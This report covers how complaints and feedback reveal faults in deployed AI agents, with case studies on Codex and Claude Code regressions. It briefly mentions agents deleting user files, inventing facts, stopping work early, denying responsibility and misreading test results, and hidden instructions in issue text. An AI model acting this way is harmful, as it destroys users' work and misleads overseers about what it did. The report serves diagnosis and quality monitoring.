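Many messages sent through a feedback form don't report a fault. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, analysed more than 50 million items of feedback sent over a year to six services of the Chinese platform WeChat. According to their classifier, the share that concerned faults ranged from 11% for the workplace service to 67% for the main messaging app. The rest included questions and feature suggestions. The messaging app makes users choose a category step by step before they can write, which may discourage irrelevant messages but also some real reports.

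In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) automated part of this work for Codex's public list of issues by adding programs that use Codex itself to label new issues and find duplicates. The duplicate finder downloads the list in advance, so Codex can run without network access or permission to change files. This is a sensible precaution because strangers write the issues and could hide instructions in them.

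When staff merge duplicates, they should keep the technical details of each report and the number of people who sent them. If they keep only one of the 40 reports in the example above, they lose the evidence that pointed to the cluster.

### How large online services group complaints

Companies with large online services worked on grouping complaints well before AI agents were common. *iFeedback* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from Fudan University and Tencent, the company that runs WeChat. The system tracked how often combinations of words appeared in users' feedback and compared recent counts with longer-term ones. When a period looked unusual, it grouped the feedback from that period into separate issues. *Emerging App Issue Identification from User Feedback* (Gao, Zheng and Deng, 2019) reports that a related tool detected 18 emerging issues in a month when tested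 on WeChat.

Word combinations are a crude guide to meaning. *Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data* (Chen and Pei, 2024) gives examples from a video editor. Some users wrote "save" and others "export" about the same fault, while "save" also appeared in complaints about different faults. The paper's system, SkyNet, uses a small language model to sort feedback into a hierarchy of categories and raises an alarm when a category exceeds its predicted normal count. Complaints that fit no category go into a separate pool, where an unusual number of similar complaints also raises an alarm. Such a pool might have helped the coffee company whose model filed shopping-cart faults under brand voice.

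Chen and Pei, one of whom works at ByteDance, ran SkyNet on ten months of past data from three services. It reported 2,790 issues, and staff confirmed 93.0% of them as real problems. It also found 58 of the 62 severe issues from that period. iFeedback's equivalent precision was 76.2% in an earlier study, so the difference may be partly due to the data.

The text of two complaints doesn't always show that they have the same cause. *Incident-aware Duplicate Ticket Aggregation for Cloud Systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a July 2021 failure in the disk service of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure received about four times as many support tickets as usual, but nothing in their wording connected them. One customer wrote that a server hadn't started on time, another that a data-analysis cluster wouldn't open, and another that an upgrade was stuck.

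The researchers' system, iPACK, therefore uses the alerts that Azure's own monitors produce. It links alerts that belong to the same incident, links each ticket to the alert that best explains it, and then groups tickets that lead to the same incident. On three sets of Azure data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.87 and 0.94. An earlier Microsoft study, *Efficient Customer Incident Triage via Linking with System Incidents*, found that information about system incidents helped triage customers' problems 13.1 times faster on average across seven services.

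Matching complaints to alerts depends on the monitors detecting the fault. Among Azure tickets that engineers had matched to an alert, about 92% arrived after the alert, but that figure leaves out tickets with no matching alert. An agent that starts to ignore instructions may not set off an alert, since its servers are working normally. A deployer can instead link complaints to its record of changes, such as new models, edited instructions and experiments on some users.

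Newer tools use language models to group reports. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review, describes one such tool, TixFusion, which extracts the important features from each ticket before comparing them. Comparing technical details across groups would still help, because one change to an agent can have several symptoms. If a deployer cuts the time a model spends reasoning, some users might complain about skipped tests and others about misread files.

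### Reading severe reports individually

The number of reports is a reasonable first guide to a group's importance. Jiang and colleagues graded 509 known WeChat issues from level 1, the most severe, to level 5, and found that more severe issues generally drew more feedback. But one level-2 issue drew only 15 items of feedback, while a level-5 issue drew about 10,500. The data may understate the problem because they include only issues already identified. If users sent a few reports of a severe fault and nobody followed them up, it wouldn't be among the 509.

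Angry or long messages didn't reliably indicate severe issues. WeChat's game service was the only one where negative messages described apparently severe issues significantly more often than both neutral and positive ones. Support engineers told the researchers that judging severity requires knowing the service and sometimes checking the code or logs. A calm report that an agent emptied the wrong folder may therefore matter more than a long, angry complaint about its tone.

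Agents can do serious damage in a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Codex system card* lists harmful code changes and data destruction, such as deleting every file on a computer, among the risks of a coding agent. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a week and deletes a user's files in one of every 100,000, and one in twenty affected users reports it. Ten people lose files each week, but the deployer receives a report only every two weeks on average. If it waits for five reports, about 100 people will have lost their files over ten weeks.

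Somebody should therefore read every report of this kind when it arrives, however few there are. The reader needs to find out whether the damage happened and whether it could happen again, and doesn't need to calculate a rate to do so. Engineers can check later whether the behaviour is new by searching the logs of older versions.

Software that picks out these reports also needs different settings from software that counts complaints. False alarms can ruin a count, as the examples of detector errors showed, but here each one takes only a few minutes to read, whereas missing a real report could lead to more users losing their data.

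OpenAI's Codex team acted on reports of this sort in October 2025. Tibo writes that some users had seen the agent delete a file and create it again after failing to edit it. The file ends up correct if the agent finishes, but the user can lose it if something interrupts the agent after the deletion. Tibo gives no estimate of how often this happened, but the team could see the danger without one. It planned to restrict the riskiest sequences of edits within a week and to train later models out of this behaviour.

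### Choosing unreported sessions to read

Staff can also read sessions that nobody reported, but they will learn little from many sessions picked at random. In *Signals*, Chen and colleagues tested rules for choosing more informative ones. The rules detect corrections, repeated answers, requests to speak to a human, thanks, and tool calls that achieve nothing or that the agent keeps repeating. They need little compute and no language model, so a deployer could run them on every session.

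The sessions came from τ-bench, a public test in which agents handle requests to an airline and a shop. The team selected 100 sessions with the rules, 100 from those with at least ten user messages, and 100 at random. Three experts judged whether each session gave a developer enough evidence for at least one idea about improving the agent. They didn't know how the team had selected each session.

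| How the team chose sessions | Informative, all sessions | Informative, failed tasks | Informative, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| At random | 54% | 76% | 41% |

The signals clearly beat random selection, but their overall lead over the much simpler length rule could be due to chance (p = 0.232). The length rule did well partly because it picked mostly failed tasks, which are more informative anyway. When the researchers adjusted all three samples to the same mix of failures and successes, the figures were 78% for the signals, 63% for the length rule and 54% for random selection.

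There are several reasons for caution. A language model played the users, and real people may show frustration or satisfaction differently. The experts agreed only moderately about which sessions were informative, with a coefficient of 0.477, where 1 is perfect agreement. All three authors work for DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, and an independent test on real traffic would be stronger evidence. The rules also miss sessions where the agent sounds fluent and behaves normally but gets the facts wrong.

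A deployer looking for drift would have to adapt the method. The researchers left out signs of trouble in the surrounding system, such as failed connections and exceeded usage limits, because they wanted examples for improving the agent's decisions. Those signs could point directly to a server fault. An informative session may also show a weakness that predates the suspected change, so staff would need to apply the same rules to earlier sessions.

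### Reproducing a fault and testing one cause at a time

To reproduce a fault, engineers run the same request with the same files, model, settings and software version, though privacy rules may keep the original files from them. Even with the files, one attempt isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To show that a new version fails 20% of the time and the old one 10%, they need about 200 runs of each, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

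Engineers should then change one thing at a time. Suppose a deployer released a new model and new instructions on the same day. Engineers can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new instructions. If failures rise with the new instructions on both models, the instructions are the likely cause. If failures rise only when both are new, the two changes interact, and undoing either one would help.

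Complaints can have several causes, so investigators may need to keep looking after they find one. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three separate changes. The cause may also lie outside the agent. When users reported that their Codex usage limits were running out too fast, OpenAI found that its fraud-prevention systems were wrongly restricting some of their accounts.

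OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search that began with a vague complaint. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users found ChatGPT oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

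The words became still more common with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern but not the increase from one model to the next.

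The team then compared training answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers that contained them. During training, the words became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. The evidence suggests the reward had changed the model's general style, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to train a model without that reward and compare the two.

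OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then used the words less often. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before the team found the cause, used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

### The Codex investigation of October 2025

The Codex team had a harder problem, because many of its users complained about a general decline. These complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, while the team's main metrics showed nothing wrong. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time, and Tibo published the results on 31 October.

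The team began by improving the reports. Its redesigned feedback command tied each report to the hardware involved and let users mark it as "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and add a description. The team publicised the command to get enough reports to notice an anomaly in any one cluster or type of hardware. The publicity could raise the total number of reports, but engineers could still compare clusters. With new internal tools for looking up reports, they were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

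The team also reduced the number of possible causes. It moved all OpenAI staff onto the same setup as outside users, so that employees would encounter the same faults. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and began removing 80 more. Sixty such flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test.

A small team then spent a working week identifying possible causes and ruling out or fixing each one. Some older machines did slightly worse in tests, and the statistical model of user retention mentioned earlier gave this some support, so OpenAI took those machines out of service. The model also accounted for software version, operating system, time of day and subscription plan.

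The other checks included tests on the production system that served users, as well as reviews of code and logs.

| What the team checked | What it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction of long sessions | Performance fell with each compaction, and more sessions used it | Stopped summarising earlier summaries and warned users about long sessions |
| Constrained sampling | A bug made the model switch languages, with under 0.25% of sessions affected | Prepared a fix |
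| Slow tasks | The model sometimes retried commands with ever longer time limits | Began work on better handling of long processes |
| Software connecting Codex to the model | Two extra line breaks around the list of tools, with no effect on performance | No fix needed |
| Software versions from 0.40 onwards | No decline, and about 10% fewer tokens used after an improvement in version 0.45 | No fix needed |
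| Web search and two months of prompt changes | No contribution to a decline | No fix needed |

The extra line breaks show why engineers have to test a suspected cause. The team found them by reviewing more than 100 code changes and comparing the exact input the model had received over several months. An unexplained change to the input is a plausible reason for worse answers, so the team might have accepted the line breaks as the cause without further analysis.

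Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex through MCP, a common standard for such connections, though session length had stayed fairly steady. In the team's tests, Codex did better with simple setups, so it could do worse for a user who had added many tools, even if OpenAI had released nothing new.

The evidence for Tibo's conclusion that there was no single large fault is stronger than the evidence that smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour explain the complaints. The sampling bug was too rare to explain a widespread decline, but Tibo doesn't estimate how much the hardware, compaction or complex setups contributed, or show whether complaints fell after the fixes. Some complaints may have come from rising expectations, which none of these tests would have measured.

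### A fault that the investigation missed

The search missed at least one serious fault that was present during that week. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes a security routine in Codex version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. Before the main program started, the routine deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Some programs that Codex ran then fell back on much slower methods without warning. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds.

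The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI thanked johnzfitch and confirmed that the fault could make programs more than ten times slower.

The Codex team had tested the affected version in October, presumably on machines that didn't need the deleted settings, since the fault affected only certain setups, such as some used for scientific computing. Measuring server speed wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because the slow programs ran on users' own computers.

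The fault could have caused some of the complaints that tasks took too long, and perhaps some of the retries with longer time limits, but nobody has shown that it did. It can't have caused the September complaints, which came before version 0.43 came out.

Several people had reported that their settings disappeared inside Codex, a more specific symptom than slowness. The user johnzfitch found the cause by matching these reports to the code change that had introduced the routine. A short program that displayed the settings from within Codex then confirmed the match. If the team had filed the reports under "slow", it would have mixed them with complaints about busy servers and long conversations.

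### Automated investigation in 2026

By 2026 deployers were giving agents more of this work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe the system at Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name. Cursor treats any unknown error in a tool call as a bug. It sorts expected errors by cause, such as a model mistake, a supplier outage or a user cancellation, and raises an alarm when their rate is well above the baseline. Each tool and each model has its own baseline because models make mistakes at different rates.

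Once a week, an agent searches Cursor's logs for problems that are new or suddenly more common, then opens or updates a ticket with its findings. Other agents start on the fixes. Heule and Katz report that Cursor cut unexpected tool errors to about a tenth of their previous level during a concentrated effort, but they don't say how many of the agent's tickets were correct. The logs can reveal errors that no user reported, but they are less useful when an agent edits the wrong file without causing an error. For such cases, Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied.

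OpenAI has published figures for a similar system that investigates slowdowns in ChatGPT. According to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026), agents ran more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the cause in more than 600. About 400 of those led to a proposed fix. Of the fixes engineers shipped, about 50 matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and about 15 were exactly what the agents had written.

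Finding the cause in a third of cases is useful when the investigations start automatically. But a slowdown is easier to investigate than most complaints about behaviour, because investigators can check whether it persists by timing it. To investigate a complaint that an agent has become careless, someone first has to decide what counts as careless and build a test for it.

Engineers also have to check that a fix has worked. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and a day later said the fix was complete. A reply in the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* also said that OpenAI had fixed the problem. One user asked when, since there had apparently been no new software version, and another wrote that Codex still got stuck. An earlier post in the thread had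 described a different symptom: simple bugs now took many more prompts to fix. A deployer that had grouped these posts as one problem might have closed both complaints after fixing only one of them.

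## How complaints exposed three periods of faults in Claude

Anthropic has twice published the causes and dates of faults that users had complained about, so outsiders can check how well complaints worked as a warning. In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. In March 2026, the company reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and two later changes made the agent's work worse between 26 March and 20 April. Complaints prompted Anthropic to investigate both times, but five of the six faults lasted more than a week.

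### The server bugs of August and September 2025

Some users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, Anthropic opened an investigation and found three bugs that overlapped in time.

The routing error began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle a context window of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and at first about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were ordinary ones sent to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

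About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share can be much higher than the share of requests misrouted because each user sends many messages. If every message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 36 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the errors clustered because the server that answered one message usually received the follow-ups too, so some users had whole conversations go wrong while others noticed nothing.

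The output corruption began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one according to those probabilities. The faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which produced the stray Thai characters mentioned earlier and obvious syntax errors in code. The corruption affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

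Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice from Anthropic about a fault that lasted 56.5 hours, until the early morning of 28 August. The dates and models match those of the output corruption. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from the Opus models five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

The token-selection bug was the hardest to reproduce. Before drawing a token, Claude's software narrows the choice to the most likely ones. On TPUs, this means comparing probabilities across several chips. Because some calculations were more precise than others, the chips sometimes ranked different tokens first, and the most likely token could be dropped from the list. Anthropic had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it removed the workaround and released new code meant to fix the inconsistent rankings.

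The workaround had been hiding a worse bug. A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. Turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug, and withdrew the code from that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

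The reports about Opus 3 show why a deployer should keep reading complaints after its first fixes. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company told users on 9 September that it had found and resolved two bugs. One of them remained in Opus 3 for three more days.

### The lowered default of March 2026

Anthropic set Claude Code's reasoning effort to high when it introduced Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This setting influences how long the model reasons. Some users complained that Claude now used too many tokens and thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box inside the program.

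Anthropic therefore chose the lower default deliberately and announced it. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also told users on X on 6 March how to change the setting. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users thought the company hadn't drawn attention to the change. At the time, subscribers using the Pro versions of Cowork (another Anthropic agent) or the Claude desktop program couldn't change the setting.

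Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the high default on 7 April and called the earlier decision "the wrong tradeoff".

User feedback contributed to both decisions. If complaints about delays fell after 4 March while complaints about quality rose, the total might have barely changed, so a deployer would have had to count the two kinds separately to see the shift. Many users stayed on medium, but they didn't necessarily prefer it, since people often leave defaults alone and some didn't know this one had changed.

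### The two faults that followed

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to its reasons for each edit. To save computing, Anthropic's servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary cache, which they clear after a period of inactivity. If the user comes back after that, the servers have to process the whole conversation again, which counts against the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Cherny's example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which the first message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of the allowance.

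On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

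The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes led users to complain that their usage limits were running out too fast. Staff who sorted complaints by symptom would have put these in a different group from the complaints about forgetfulness.

Long-idle sessions are routine for some people, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. Commenting on Anthropic's account, Willison counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated that they took up more prompting time than new sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

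Anthropic then added the brevity instruction on 16 April, together with Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. While still investigating the earlier complaints, engineers removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did. One test in a broader set showed that the brevity instruction lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

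Complaints had prompted the search, but Anthropic credits the new tests with finding the instruction's effect and mentions no complaint that pointed to it.

### How long detection took

The table gives the dates Anthropic has disclosed. The time to a fix is the time from when each fault began until it was removed from the models or products named.

| Fault | Began | First known complaints | Investigation began | Fixed | Time to fix |
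|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | Early August, but not clearly about this fault | Late August | 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | 30 days to first fix |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | Not disclosed | Late August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 and 8 days |
| Token-selection bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not disclosed | Late August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 9 and 17 days |
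| Lowered default | 4 March 2026 | Soon after the change | Early March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 20 April | 4 days |

In 2025 the routing error had been present for about three weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation, and the first fix came about a week later, so faster alarms would have helped more than faster diagnosis or decisions. In 2026 the company began looking into complaints within days of lowering the default, but took a month to reverse that decision and more than a week of work to trace the erased reasoning. Faster diagnosis and decisions would have helped more that year.

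Anthropic hasn't published daily complaint counts for either period, so outsiders can't calculate when a statistical alarm would have gone off, or how many false alarms the same settings would have produced in ordinary months.

Engineers can respond much faster to a fault that produces errors the servers record than to one that produces fluent but careless answers, which the servers don't record as errors. On 27 November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 began to return more errors than usual. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced at 10:34 UTC that the company had identified the cause, and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix.

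### Why the reports looked like ordinary variation

The routing error affected 0.8% of requests, far too few to stand out in an overall complaint rate, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed. It may not have caused most of the complaints in early August, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

By the end of the month, the reports contradicted each other, but two conflicting reports about the same model could both have been accurate. One person might have had a whole conversation go badly, another might have seen a Thai word in an English answer, and a third might have had no trouble. Misrouting rates also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

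Complaints then jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change. Engineers didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine and Anthropic had no clear way to match reports to its recent changes. A simple record of changes beside the complaint counts would have given them an obvious reason to suspect the traffic change. The privacy controls discussed earlier also kept engineers from reading many of the failed conversations.

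The complaints of spring 2026 were confusing for a similar reason. The lowered default affected people who hadn't chosen their own setting, and the erased reasoning affected people who returned to old sessions. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion from April 2026, several developers said they had seen no decline. Some gave the agent small, closely specified tasks, and one said their team always made it research and plan before editing, which may have made up for the missing reasoning.

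### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test that checks only the finished work can pass an agent that made several mistakes along the way, even though a user watching the agent would see them all.

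Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This may have helped with faults in those systems. In 2026 the company could confirm immediately that its servers were unaffected, but the new faults were in Claude Code's harness.

The bug that erased reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so quick tests missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

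The brevity instruction raises a statistical problem because small drops in performance take many test attempts to detect. Suppose an agent passes 70% of test tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. By the formula given earlier, engineers would need about 3,800 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With a few hundred, they would usually see no significant change.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests whenever it changes the agent's instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less intelligent. It also ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the reasoning bug. When given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

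### What five identifiable sessions added

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the 2026 faults by sending reports through the feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples. An exchange on Hacker News in early April shows how such reports help.

Cherny, who posts there as bcherny, had explained the lower default and told users how to raise it. One user objected that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort. Cherny asked for the identifier of a reported session so that the team could check whether there was a fault "or if it's within variance". Another user posted five identifiers.

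After reading the five transcripts, Cherny wrote that every request had used high effort, so the lower default couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that varies how long the model reasons on each turn, and suggested turning it off.

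The evidence for that diagnosis is limited. Adaptive thinking is supposed to skip reasoning on easy turns, so engineers would also need to know how often Claude skips it and still gets the answer right. One user said that turning the feature off made a huge difference, but the user who had posted the identifiers also turned it off and soon reported more bad sessions. Anthropic didn't list adaptive thinking among the three causes in its April postmortem. Still, Cherny used the transcripts to rule out one explanation within hours, which he couldn't have done with only complaints that Claude felt worse.

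### One developer's logs

The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that a LinkedIn post linked the account name to her.

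The logs apparently came from her collaborator Ben Vanik. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the full analysis from records of its own work, and benvanik (2026) published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March–1 April |
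|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given for the period |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |

Vanik's messages changed too. The share showing signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards, and the number of corrections of Claude for denying responsibility for a problem rose from 6 to 13.

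The number of files read per edit is especially useful because it measures the agent's behaviour and doesn't depend directly on the user's patience. Another developer in the Hacker News discussion counted the swearing in their own messages and found that it had roughly doubled in a week, but wrote that either the model or their patience had degraded.

The rise in interruptions is much too large to be chance. The published percentages imply about 15 interruptions in 16,000 tool calls in the first period and about 570 in 97,000 between 8 and 23 March. But Vanik's work changed over the same weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, and in early March he increased the number to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Even an unchanged agent may have needed more correction on the new projects. One commenter also suggested that the agents had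 produced so much code that it had become hard for any agent to work on.

Some of the figures are unreliable. The analysis reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. But it also lists 5,608 user prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. So the February records are probably incomplete and the real increase much smaller.

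Vanik also wrote a script to detect phrases such as "good stopping point" and make Claude continue working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and, according to the analysis, never before then. However, he had added each phrase after an incident in which Claude tried to stop too early. A list built from later failures will match the later period better. For a fair comparison, somebody would have to collect phrases from both periods without knowing which was which.

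Vanik's interruptions rose twelvefold, but the rate among other users in *SWE-chat* stayed roughly level over the same months. His long, unsupervised sessions may have been unusually sensitive to a loss of reasoning, or the changes in his work may account for much of the difference.

### Which claims held up

The complaint's analysis had linked the decline to a change in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied on 6 April that this change affected only the display, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. But he agreed that adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, and the lower default in March could have affected how much Claude reasoned.

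| Claim in the analysis | Anthropic's account | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less in March | The company had lowered the default effort | Confirmed in general, but not the estimated size of the drop |
| The agent's work was still getting worse in late March | A bug began to erase reasoning on 26 March | The timing fits |
| Claude began reading less before edits in mid-February | Adaptive thinking had just become the default | No confirmed cause |
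| The decline was linked to hiding the reasoning | Only the display had changed | Not confirmed |
| Claude reasoned less when the servers were busy | The company never intentionally degrades its models | Not confirmed |

The two accounts differ most on the decline in mid-February. Claude read 6.3 files per edit in the week of 2 February and 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort setting. Adaptive thinking or a change in the tasks could explain this. Laurenzo also said that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests. If that is right, the lower default wasn't the main cause.

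InfoQ notes that Anthropic's postmortem didn't verify every claim in the analysis, but that the symptoms closely fitted the three causes the postmortem identified. That seems right for late March but overstated for February. The analysis is good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed in Vanik's sessions, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Users' criticism of the response

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes people who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Some had cancelled their subscriptions. According to vibecodehq, Cherny had also confirmed that, beyond the changes he had described, he knew of no internal change that could have caused the regression. Hacker News users objected that Laurenzo's complaint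 stayed closed on GitHub even after Cherny had acknowledged a possible problem with adaptive thinking.

The postmortem appeared on 23 April. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, called it constructive in LeadDev but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Nolan that a month was too long to wait. His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, compared with the 3% that Anthropic measured for the brevity instruction alone.

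Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent, pointing to its public list of updates and the detailed postmortem. It also denied the most popular theory among users, that it had degraded Claude because it was short of computing power. Users had some reason to suspect this, since Cherny had cited token use as well as speed as a reason for lowering the default. But complaints alone couldn't show whether Anthropic was trying to save computing power or make its product faster.

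The dispute could also leave the deployer with fewer of the detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. Users who think a company will blame them have less reason to send it a careful report, and may complain in public or leave instead.

### Complaints without a confirmed fault

These cases make complaints look more reliable than they are, because Anthropic wrote its postmortems after finding real faults, and a company that investigates and finds nothing has less to publish. OpenAI's Codex report is a partial exception, since OpenAI published it despite finding no single large fault. Willison called the August 2025 fault notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

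Suppose users of an agent complain in 20 waves, and real faults cause three of them. If the deployer publishes reports on all three but on only one of the other 17, users will be right in 75% of the published cases but 15% of all cases. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real numbers. The log analysis has a similar bias, because developers whose logs show no change rarely publish them.

The detection times also understate how long faults go unnoticed, because they include only faults that someone eventually found. OpenAI's investigators overlooked a slowdown in Codex that lasted more than three months.

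Later complaints about Claude remain unresolved. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote in July that over several weeks Claude had begun to misread harmless requests as sinister or controversial. The cause could have been a new model, stricter safeguards or a fault. A deployer could check the complaint by giving older and newer versions the same harmless requests.

In September, The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) collected Hacker News complaints about the newly released Claude Fable 5.1 and other models. The blog exists to document AI's drawbacks, so its selection probably leans towards complaints, though it acknowledges that other users defended the models. One complaint was specific enough to test: a Claude Opus model had run software tests, searched the results for the word "PASS" and missed the failures. As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have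 published a postmortem on either set of complaints. Axios had suggested in April that people might simply be getting used to what had once impressed them. That couldn't account for the faults Anthropic later confirmed, but it could still explain some of these complaints.
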